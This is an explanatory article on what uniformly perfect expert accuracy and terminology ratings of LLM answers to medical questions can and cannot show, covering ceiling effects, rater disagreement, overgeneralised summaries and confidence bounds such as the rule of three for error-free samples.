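# Zero-variance accuracy scores in LLM evaluation: what perfect ratings show about scientific correctness

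## What does it mean for every accuracy score to be perfect?

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many people now ask them medical and scientific questions. Researchers evaluate LLMs by giving one or more models a set of questions and scoring the answers. A computer can do the scoring when each question has one short right answer. When an answer is several paragraphs of explanation, researchers usually ask experts to read and rate it.

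When experts give every answer the highest mark on the scale, the scores are identical, so their variance is zero. Perfect scores may mean that the models made no scientific errors, but they can also result from easy questions, a scale with too few steps, or experts who overlook mistakes.

### The usual study

In most evaluations of this kind, researchers put a fixed list of questions to every model, remove the models' names and give the responses to a few experts, or raters. The raters score each response (one model's answer to one question) separately on several criteria, such as correctness and completeness. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, for instance, five gynaecologists read 90 responses to questions about high-risk human papillomavirus, the virus behind most cervical cancers. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, safety,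 agreement with guidelines, completeness and understandability. For accuracy, a 5 meant "completely correct" and a 4 meant "generally correct with only minor omissions".

Researchers have not agreed on a term for correctness or a way to measure it. *Large language model use in clinical oncology*, a review of studies on cancer, found 26 different terms. Twenty of the studies used a Likert scale, which is numbered from worst to best. Eight of those scales had five steps, seven had four and three had ten. Other studies only sorted answers into right and wrong. Full marks are easier to get on some of these scales than on others, so "perfect accuracy" can mean different things in different papers.

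Some researchers also rate whether a response uses the right technical terms in their accepted sense. *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Health Consultations* (Shen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) rated scientific accuracy and terminology accuracy on separate five-point scales, since a response can use the right terms and still be factually wrong.

### A study in which nothing varies

In a hypothetical study, three models each answer the same ten questions, which gives 30 responses. Two raters score every response from 1 to 5, once for correctness and once for terminology. Each criterion therefore gets 60 ratings, and all of them are 5s.

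The mean, the sum of the ratings divided by their number, is 5 on both criteria. The variance measures how far the ratings spread around the mean. For n ratings x₁ to xₙ with mean m, it is

variance = [(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / (n − 1)

and the standard deviation (SD) is its square root. Squares cannot be negative, so the sum is zero only if every rating equals the mean. In the invented study each term is (5 − 5)² = 0, and the standard deviation is 0. One dissenting 4 among the 60 ratings would already change the printed result, to a mean of 4.98 and a standard deviation of 0.13. When a paper of ordinary size reports 5.00 ± 0.00, then, no rating at all fell short. (Several common measures of agreement between raters have no defined value in this situation, because their formulas divide by the variation.)

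If the mean score is the highest the scale allows, the variance must be zero, because no higher score exists to offset a lower one. But the variance can also be zero when the answers are imperfect. *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability*, a test of five models on high blood pressure in pregnancy, reports an accuracy of 4.00 ± 0.00 for Gemini because all 20 of its answers got a 4 out of 5, the mark for minor omissions or imprecision.

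The median is the middle score when all the scores are in order, so it can be perfect even when many individual scores are not. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for high-myopia multiple-choice question generation*, two ophthalmologists rated exam questions that five models had written. For the rigour of the content, the median and both quartiles were 5 for every model. Up to a quarter of the scores could still be lower, and the ratings did vary.

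Uniformly perfect scores are the extreme case of a ceiling effect, in which scores cluster so near the top of a scale that it cannot distinguish among the best answers. The effect begins well before the variance reaches zero. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) had three orthodontists score 312 responses to concerns about braces and aligners. 88% of the accuracy scores and 92% of the safety scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, and neither criterion separated the three models on the English responses. Empathy, comprehensiveness and personalisation did, but those differences disappeared once they adjusted for the greater length of Gemini's answers.

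Patients and scientists want to know the true error rate, which is the share of responses to a defined kind of question that contain an error, whether or not anyone notices. The kind of question must be defined because the error rate can vary with it. A model may almost never make a mistake when someone asks what diabetes is, but make mistakes fairly often on drug doses for a patient with failing kidneys. The raters in the invented study recorded no errors in 30 responses, but the true error rate can still be above zero because raters can miss errors and 30 responses put only a loose upper bound on it.

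### A real case: peripheral artery disease

Peripheral artery disease (PAD) reduces blood flow to the legs. In *A Comparison of a Customized Peripheral Artery Disease (PAD)-Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, Cherif, Alagna and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots ten questions that patients often ask about the disease, such as "What is PAD?" and "How can I be tested for PAD?" They asked all of them on a single day in October 2025. Three of the chatbots were general products (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The researchers built the fourth, VERA, on the older model GPT-4o and gave it a library of vetted sources and an instruction to write for a fifth-grade reader.

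Seven members of the research team, five surgeons or surgical trainees and two specialist nurses, scored the 40 responses without seeing which chatbot had written them. For accuracy, 1 meant significant factual problems, 2 partly correct, 3 mostly correct and 4 completely correct. The table gives averages over the ten questions. The accuracy and comprehensiveness averages come from the per-question means that Cherif and colleagues published.

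| Chatbot | Accuracy (1–4) | Comprehensiveness (1–4) | Understandability | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA | 3.30 | 1.99 | 100% | 35% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 3.73 | 3.66 | 100% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.66 | 3.54 | 100% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.51 | 3.23 | 100% | 40% |

None of the 40 responses got full marks from all seven experts, although 34 had a median accuracy score of 4, which would look close to a perfect result on its own. The highest mean for any response was 3.86, which is what six 4s and one 3 give. One strict expert could explain the lost point on the best responses, but not the spread on the others. VERA's answer on medicines has a median of 2, quartiles of 2 and 4 and a mean of 2.86. Only one set of seven whole-number scores fits those figures, with four experts giving the answer a 2 (partly correct) and three giving it a 4 (completely correct). If the panel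 had included only those three, the answer would have had a perfect score with no variance.

Across all the accuracy ratings, the experts agreed no more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa was −0.006, where 0 means chance agreement). The chatbots did not differ significantly in accuracy on any single question. Pooling the questions gave a significant overall difference, but no difference between any two chatbots remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

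The chatbots' comprehensiveness scores differed on eight of the ten questions, and VERA scored below each of the others, as one might expect of a system instructed to keep things simple. The same experts rated the same responses for both comprehensiveness and accuracy, on scales with the same number of steps, so neither a shortage of questions nor a general reluctance to give low marks can fully explain why the accuracy scores were so close.

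Understandability is a true case of zero variance, since all four chatbots scored 100% with a standard deviation of 0 on the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, a checklist that gives the percentage of applicable items a text meets. But a standard readability formula put VERA's responses at a median school grade of 6.6 and Gemini's at 9.0. Readability formulas count things like the length of words and sentences, so they measure something narrower than understanding. Still, the checklist scores could not reflect this gap of more than two school years, because the texts had already met every applicable item. Actionability, which comes from the same tool and concerns whether readers can tell what to do next, was low for every chatbot. Cherif and colleagues suggest this was partly because the questions asked for explanations rather than advice.

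### How close other studies come

No published study found so far has zero variance on both correctness and terminology. Shen and colleagues used both criteria, but the six models' overall averages ranged from 3.76 to 4.53 out of 5. The closest cases have zero variance on correctness alone, and usually for only one of several models.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Preoperative Patient Education in Superior Capsular Reconstruction*, three sports medicine doctors rated answers to 11 questions about a shoulder operation. Gemini scored 5.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00 for accuracy, logic and potential risk, while Claude averaged 4.48 for accuracy. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* reports a similar pattern over 20 questions, with DeepSeek at 5.00 ± 0.00, ChatGPT-5.2 at 4.60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 4.35. The lower scores show that the raters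 were willing to take marks off and that the scale had room for it, but not that the raters would have caught every kind of error. An expert who shares a misconception with the best model, for example, will mark down only the others.

Zero variance is more likely in a small study. *Feasibility evaluation of large language models in anesthesia-specific post-operative care instructions* scored three outputs per model on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 both got 2.00 ± 0.00 for accuracy, and Gemini got 1.00 ± 0.00. With only three outputs per model and three possible scores, identical ratings are unsurprising, and the study presents its statistics as descriptive only.

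A model can also score perfectly on one criterion and make errors on another. Muntean, Marginean and colleagues (2024), in *A Qualitative Evaluation of ChatGPT4 and PaLM2's Response to Patient's Questions*, tested 2023 models on 133 questions about age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. The two ophthalmologists who rated the answers both gave ChatGPT4 a 5 for comprehension on all 133 questions, but both gave it a 5 for agreement with scientific consensus on only 118. The wording helps explain the difference, because the raters judged comprehension by whether an answer contained "any evidence" of correct reading, and almost any relevant answer does.

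A yes-or-no question about serious errors is the bluntest scale. The 20 evaluators in *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models* made 960 ratings of 480 responses about immunology and recorded no definite critical errors. However, they marked 54 ratings "uncertain", and their graded scores for the same responses varied widely. The paper therefore warns against assuming that responses without critical errors have no consequential shortcomings.

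### Four explanations

All three models in the invented study have perfect scores, so there is no lower score to show what the raters would have marked down. Four explanations fit this result.

The scores may be perfect because the answers are right. This is the usual interpretation, and with current models it is often plausible. If all 30 responses agree with the best available evidence and use terms correctly, competent raters should give 60 fives on each criterion.

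The questions may have been easy. If so, all 30 responses are still right, but any decent model would handle these questions well, and the scores are little evidence of accuracy on harder ones. Frequently asked questions may be easy for models because textbooks and health websites have answered them many times. Cherif and colleagues acknowledge that using more than ten questions might have differentiated their chatbots better.

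Every score may also be perfect because the scale can't rank one correct answer above another. Suppose one model correctly says that a drug lowers the risk of stroke, while another adds by how much, in which patients and on what evidence. If a 5 means "completely correct", both get a 5, even if the raters see the difference.

Finally, the raters may have missed errors. A rater may be in a hurry, know the field but not the particular point, or trust a paragraph too much because it is fluent. The split over VERA's answer on medicines shows how much a score can depend on the rater, although some of the disagreement may have been about what "partially correct" means, not the facts.

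All four explanations can be partly correct at once. Suppose that 28 of the 30 responses in the invented study are right, largely because the questions were common, and that some of the 28 are much more informative than others. Suppose the other two repeat a recommendation that was withdrawn in a newer guideline, which neither rater has read. The true error rate on these ten questions is then 2 in 30, or about 7%, but the published table would still show 5.00 ± 0.00 for every model.

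## What do ratings of correctness and terminology measure?

An accuracy score can reflect several qualities at once. A rater who gives a response 5 out of 5 may mean that its claims are true, that none overstates the evidence, that it omits nothing important, that its sources exist and support it, or that it uses technical terms correctly. A response can have some of these qualities without the others, so the meaning of a perfect score depends on which ones the raters checked.

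Published studies often define accuracy in a way that combines correctness with completeness. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*, Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues (2026) put 15 questions to five chatbots, and two investigators scored the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 2. An answer earned a 2 if it contained every essential point of a reference answer and no factual error, and a 1 if it left out an essential point or contained a minor inaccuracy. Gemini averaged 1.33, which corresponds to five 2s and ten 1s, but the accuracy scores don't show how many of those ten answers contained a false statement.

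The separate completeness scores imply that only three of Gemini's answers failed to cover the essential points adequately. At least seven of the ten must therefore have lost their mark for an inaccuracy, unless the investigators applied the two scales inconsistently. A similar inference isn't possible for sources, because Alshahrani and colleagues did not score fabricated citations or outdated guidance separately. They caution that their scales were not designed to detect such faults.

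### Right terms, false claim

Correctness and terminology are easiest to tell apart in a single sentence. This one is invented:

> Glucagon, a hormone from the alpha cells of the pancreas, lowers blood glucose by inhibiting glycogenolysis, the breakdown of glycogen in the liver.

The sentence uses the right terms in their accepted senses. Glucagon is a hormone secreted by alpha cells, and glycogenolysis is the breakdown of glycogen, the form in which the liver stores glucose. But the sentence has the relation backwards, because glucagon raises blood glucose, partly by stimulating glycogenolysis. It deserves full marks for terminology and very low marks for correctness.

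The reverse also happens:

> Glucagon raises blood glucose through gluconeogenesis, in which the liver breaks its glycogen down into glucose.

Here the account of what happens in the liver is right, but the name is wrong. Gluconeogenesis means making new glucose from other substances, such as amino acids. One rater might take marks off for terminology only, while a stricter one might also take them off for correctness, since "this process is gluconeogenesis" is a factual claim. A study needs a written rule for cases like this, where the two criteria overlap.

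Some responses contain very few technical terms to rate. If a chatbot writes for young readers that "the pancreas can tell the liver to release sugar", a 5 for terminology means only that it misused no terms.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

A claim can also be broader than the evidence for it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten LLMs for this problem by comparing 4,900 of their summaries with the original texts, which came from leading medical and general science journals. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles.

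Two experts classified the conclusions in each text as restricted or generalised. A conclusion counted as generalised if it had at least one of three features:

- It was a generic, a statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or percentage, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It was in the present tense, so that "the drug reduced pain" in a particular trial became "the drug reduces pain".
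- It recommended an action, where the original only described a result.

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, reclassified 100 of them and largely agreed with the experts (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

All ten models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which contained a generalised conclusion. The table gives the share of summaries that contained one, first after a plain request for a summary and then after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means that Peters and Chin-Yee did not test that combination.

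| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The paper's best-known result, that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, comes from subtracting the abstracts' 20%. In the full statistical analysis, all but four of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to generalise. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better when asked.

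For 100 of the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the LLM summaries with ones that specialists had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the LLM summaries as in the specialists'.

These rates describe models from 2025 and earlier. In a critical blog post, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the same three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably find the same broadening. As Grawitch says, this was a test on one text, so it is only a hint that newer models behave differently.

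Grawitch's main objection is that the coding detects wording broader than the abstract's, but does not establish that the broader claim is unjustified. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that they did not assess whether the broader claims were justified, so the percentages in the table are not rates of scientific error. They argue, however, that someone who asks for a summary wants the scope of the original. The objection matters more for ordinary questions than for summaries. If ten good trials agree that a drug reduces pain, "the drug reduces pain" is a fair answer to a patient's question, even though it would count as an overgeneralisation of any one trial.

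### Why a fact-checker could pass such a summary

One of the LLaMA 3.3 summaries was about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original conclusion was that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on body mass index. The summary called dulaglutide an effective and safe option for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease.

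A rater who checks this summary one fact at a time will find it correct that dulaglutide treats type 2 diabetes, that the trial was in young people and that the drug helped control their blood sugar. The summary omits the 26-week period, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass, but these omissions leave no false statement for the rater to find. Even the word "safe" may not stand out, because doctors already prescribe the drug. To notice the change, the rater has to compare the summary with the original and check which patients, period and outcomes each claim covers.

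Expert raters may overlook claims that are too broad because they read them more narrowly than lay people do. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) asked 192 lay people and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine, to rate how widely research conclusions applied and how credible they were. Lay people judged generics such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" to be more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A cardiologist might therefore rate the statin sentence as correct with the right group of patients in mind, while a patient takes it to cover everyone. The participants were not grading chatbot answers, so applying these results to raters is an inference.

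Claims can also go beyond the evidence in ways that Peters and Chin-Yee did not code. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes software for automating systematic reviews, lists 12 patterns of overclaiming that the software checks for. They include causal verbs for observational findings, conclusions about safety from data on efficacy alone, and reports of "no difference" from studies too small to detect one. A response can make any of these errors while using every technical term correctly.

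### What jargon does to a weak explanation

Technical terms can also make a poor explanation more appealing. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments on this with 6,698 participants. One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular explanation restated the fact: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A version of the same length with jargon was "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released." (Electrons are charged leptons.) A third version kept the plain text and added jargon. Participants rated explanations from 1 to 7.

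Plain circular explanations scored about 2.8 for satisfaction. Adding jargon raised this score by about 0.7 points and had no clear effect on how comprehensible people rated the explanations. Replacing plain words with jargon raised satisfaction by 0.4 points but lowered comprehensibility ratings by about half a point.

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. In another experiment, participants read complete explanations. The one for the candy described how crushing sugar produces static electricity and how the discharge leads to visible light. Adding jargon to these explanations did not make them more satisfying, and replacing plain words with jargon made them less satisfying. Both changes made the explanations harder to understand.

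Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice a gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. Participants did report fewer gaps when a circular explanation contained jargon. Invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", had the same effect, so participants cannot have been relying on knowledge of the terms. The effect shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation.

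All the participants were lay people, and the researchers had picked topics that would be unfamiliar to them. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that better-informed or more sceptical readers might respond differently. A physicist would see that colliding electrons do little to explain why candy glows. But a surgeon reading about the metabolism of a drug may be closer to a lay reader than one would expect. The experiments do not show whether jargon sways such a rater, or how far being more satisfied with an explanation would raise the marks a rater gives it for correctness.

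A circular explanation can score well on correctness and terminology even if raters notice that it is circular. "Crushed candy glows because crushing it can produce light" contains no false claim, so if it were reworded with the proper terms, it could get a 5 on both criteria and still explain nothing. Raters could mark it down only on a criterion such as completeness or depth.

### Criteria that come apart

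When raters score several qualities separately, the results can differ widely. In *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy*, Güvercin, Koçak and Aytekin (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o 20 common questions about vaccines. Nine specialists in public health, paediatrics and infectious diseases scored the answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria.

| Criterion | Mean | Standard deviation |
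|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| Scientific accuracy | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Comprehensiveness | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Actionability | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Correction of misinformation | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Source attribution | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Scientific accuracy meant agreement with current evidence and accepted medical literature, and source attribution meant referring to reliable sources or organisations. About 68% of the accuracy scores were 9 or 10, compared with 19% of the source attribution scores. Because of this difference, a general reluctance to give low marks cannot fully explain the high accuracy scores, as in the study of peripheral artery disease. A single "overall accuracy" score would have obscured the difference.

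Nobody had asked ChatGPT for sources, as Güvercin and colleagues point out, so its low score for them reflects what it volunteers rather than what it can provide. They also connect the result to the tendency of LLMs to invent references. But omitting sources and inventing them are different faults, and the criterion did not separate them. The nine experts agreed no better than chance on the actual marks for sources, perhaps because they had different ideas of what an answer without sources deserves.

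### Does the score measure what its name promises?

This issue is called construct validity, or whether a score measures what it is named for. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied it in LLM benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. With a team of 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading machine learning and language processing conferences.

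About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the concepts they defined, such as harmlessness, are contested. Only 53% gave any evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. In 61%, the benchmark was meant to measure a combination of several abilities. For example, solving a problem in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, takes reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic, so a wrong answer does not show which of these failed. Bean and colleagues advise researchers to define what they are measuring, say what they leave out, and score the components separately where they can.

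Few of these benchmarks used human ratings, so the percentages do not apply to studies with expert panels. The advice still applies, because "accuracy" in those studies is often a composite too. A panel that scores truth, scope, omissions, sources and terminology separately can report which of them was perfect.

Scores in separate columns of a table may not measure separate qualities. Researchers usually test this by checking whether scores for the same quality correlate more strongly than scores for different qualities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another LLM, predicted similar model rankings more strongly than a shared subject did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138), so two scores can agree because researchers obtained them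 in the same way.

When the same person rates correctness and terminology, the two scores have the same format, are affected by the same gaps in knowledge, and are usually based on a single reading of the response. If every score is a 5, nobody can check whether the rater distinguished between the two criteria, because a correlation requires scores that vary. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks from their main analysis because the models' scores on them were too close together.

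### Do two perfect scores count twice?

Suppose that a rater has given a response a 5 for correctness, and that the odds that it really is correct are now 9 to 1, or 90%. The same rater then gives it a 5 for terminology. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (share of right responses that get a 5 for terminology) / (share of wrong responses that get a 5 for terminology)

where both shares refer only to responses that already have a 5 for correctness. If the shares are 98% and 95%, the probability that the response is correct rises from 90% to 90.3%. If they are 98% and 50%, it rises to 94.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show what matters, which is how often a wrong response that has already got past the rater would lose marks for its terms.

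With a single rater, that will probably be rare. Neither the false sentence about glucagon nor the summary about dulaglutide misuses a term. A rater who doesn't know enough to spot a factual error may also miss a misused term, and a good first impression can carry over from one criterion to the next (the halo effect). The terminology score would be better evidence if a different person, who had not seen the correctness score, checked each term against a glossary. Even then, the check would mainly catch errors like the one about gluconeogenesis, where the mistake is in the name.

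In the invented study of 30 responses, the 60 ratings of five for terminology are some evidence that the three models use technical terms properly. They add very little to the 60 fives for correctness.

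## How many errors can a perfect sample hide?

Even if raters miss nothing, so that a 5 for correctness always means a response has no scientific errors, a perfect score only shows that the responses in the study were correct. The model's true error rate covers all the responses it would give to questions of that kind, and a model that sometimes makes mistakes can get through a short test without making one. If 2% of its responses contain an error, there is a 55% chance that 30 responses will all be correct.

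### The rule of three

Let p be the true error rate. Suppose also that the responses are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Each response is right with probability 1 − p, and all n of them are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises, and the upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

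If none of 30 responses contains an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is 9.5%. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would be free of errors.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. The 1995 paper gave the rule for samples of more than 30, because 3/n is noticeably too high in smaller ones.

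| Responses, all correct | Upper bound on the true error rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

DeepSeek's perfect score on 20 questions about scabies is consistent with a true error rate of 13.9%. The perfect scores for three outputs in the anaesthesia study are consistent with a rate of 63.2%.

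The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written text. To show with 95% confidence that such software wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 human documents, a tester must run it on 2,995 human documents and get no wrong flags. The paper adds that the tester must fix the number of documents in advance. Someone who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a different formula.

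A sample with no errors can still hide a serious problem. In Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for scans, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. The old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients, so the new one could still have caused them twelve times as often.

### Why the usual error bars shrink to nothing

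Most error bars in LLM evaluations span the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a textbook formula that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended to the field. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. In the invented study the standard deviation is 0, so the interval runs from 5 to 5 for the mean score and from 0% to 0% for the error rate. Taken literally, these intervals would mean that 30 correct responses, or even three, prove that the models never make mistakes.

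The formula fails because it substitutes the sample's standard deviation for the unknown standard deviation of all the scores a model could get. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing versions of a model, notes that "zero observed variance does not imply zero population variance". If the true error rate is 5%, then 21% of studies with 30 responses will contain no errors, and each of those studies will give an interval of 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. A 95% interval should miss it in only 5% of studies.

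The bootstrap is a popular alternative that needs no formula for the standard error. A computer draws thousands of new samples from the observed scores, with replacement, and the interval covers the middle 95% of their means. If every observed score is a 5, every new sample contains only 5s, and the interval has no width either. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) describes the same failure for weather events that never occur in the data, because the new samples then have no variability.

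Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that both kinds of error bar could collapse to zero width when models were tested on 15 competition mathematics problems from a real benchmark. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the textbook formula when n is large.) They also simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also ran simulations and warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items, where the exact bound in the table is still valid but very wide.

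The job site Indeed takes the opposite view in a 2026 blog post that strongly recommends the bootstrap. In its simulations, the basic bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The advice may well be sound for middling scores, but the simulations did not test it on perfect ones. The simulated model was right 70% of the time and answered at least 100 questions, so a perfect sample would almost never have occurred.

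Right-or-wrong scores can take only two values, so a run of identical scores is an ordinary result and still needs a confidence interval. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) remarks that one would not normally want a confidence interval for the mean of identical values, but that is reasonable for measurements such as people's heights, which are almost never identical.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that doesn't shrink to zero width when every answer is right. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting faults in LLM output, reports a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100% for a perfect score on 180 prompts.

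Statistics programs can give a higher upper limit than the table above for the same data, because a standard 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of being wrong at each end. When the sample contains no errors, the lower end is zero and cannot be too high, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For ten correct responses, the exact upper limit is 30.8% instead of 25.9%.

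### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the error rate is below some value, which the upper bound does not. The calculation requires a prior, a statement of how likely each error rate was before the study. The usual choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), for instance, uses a uniform prior for the error bars on its accuracy plots.

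After n correct responses, Bayes' rule multiplies the uniform prior by (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the true error rate p exceeds x is then (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is the exact bound for n + 1 correct responses. For ten responses it is 23.8%. The probability that the error rate is below 5% is 43% after ten correct responses and 80% after 30. The chance that the next response is wrong is 1/(n + 2), or 8.3% after ten.

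The uniform prior gives even odds that the model is wrong more than half the time, which few people would believe of a current model and a common question. With only ten responses, the choice of prior greatly affects the estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) showed this with the beta family of priors. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* responses. The table applies three of these priors to perfect samples.

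| Prior | 95% bound before the study | After 10 correct responses | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 23.8% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 99.4% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| One error in 20 earlier responses, Beta(1, 19) | 14.6% | 9.8% | 0.9% |

The Jeffreys prior is another standard "noninformative" choice that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. Winkler and colleagues point out that more extreme priors of the same shape can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero, even with ten responses. At that extreme, the Bayesian bound is as overconfident as the textbook interval.

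Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should use what they know. For the contrast agent, they chose a prior centred on the old agent's risk of 0.15%, which lowered the bound after 167 patients from 1.8% to 0.11%. This makes sense for a hospital choosing between the two agents. It is less convincing in a published evaluation, because the prior may contain the belief that the study was meant to test. In the last row of the table, someone who had already seen a model do well starts with a bound of 14.6%, which ten perfect responses lower only to 9.8%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors so that the error bars reflect the results rather than expectations about the model, but with only ten responses, choosing a uniform prior also affects the bound.

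An upper bound can also mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. A newborn screening programme had produced about 13,000 correct negative results when the daughter of one of the authors became the first baby to test positive. Using the rule of three's bound as the test's false positive rate gave about a 2% chance that she had the disorder. Using the average of the authors' Bayesian distribution instead gave about 5%. The bound was meant to be cautious, but it made the disorder look less likely by overstating the false positive rate.

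### What counts as n

It is easy to use too large an n. The invented study has 60 ratings for correctness, and putting 60 into the formula gives a bound of 4.9%. But the second rater read the same 30 responses as the first. If neither rater ever misses an error, the second rating adds no information about the models. (Real raters do miss errors, and then a second one can help.)

The 30 responses are also not 30 independent tests, because three models answered the same ten questions. For a claim about one model, n is 10 and the bound is 25.9%. For the average error rate of the three models, n is between 10 and 30. If many websites repeat the same outdated advice, for instance, all three models may repeat it too, so asking the second and third models adds little information.

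Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective n = n / design effect

Here m is the number of responses per question, which is three. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the responses to the same question are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than responses to different questions, and 1 if the three models are always right or wrong together.

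| ρ | Design effect | Effective n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 21.4 | 13.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15 | 18.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 25.9% |

The middle rows are approximate, since the design effect describes the variance of an average and not the exact chance of seeing no errors.

We can't tell from the invented study which row applies. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that lies between groups, which is zero divided by zero when all scores are identical. Miller's correction for related questions, which tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage, doesn't help either. It adds up products of the scores' deviations from the mean, so it is zero when every score equals the mean.

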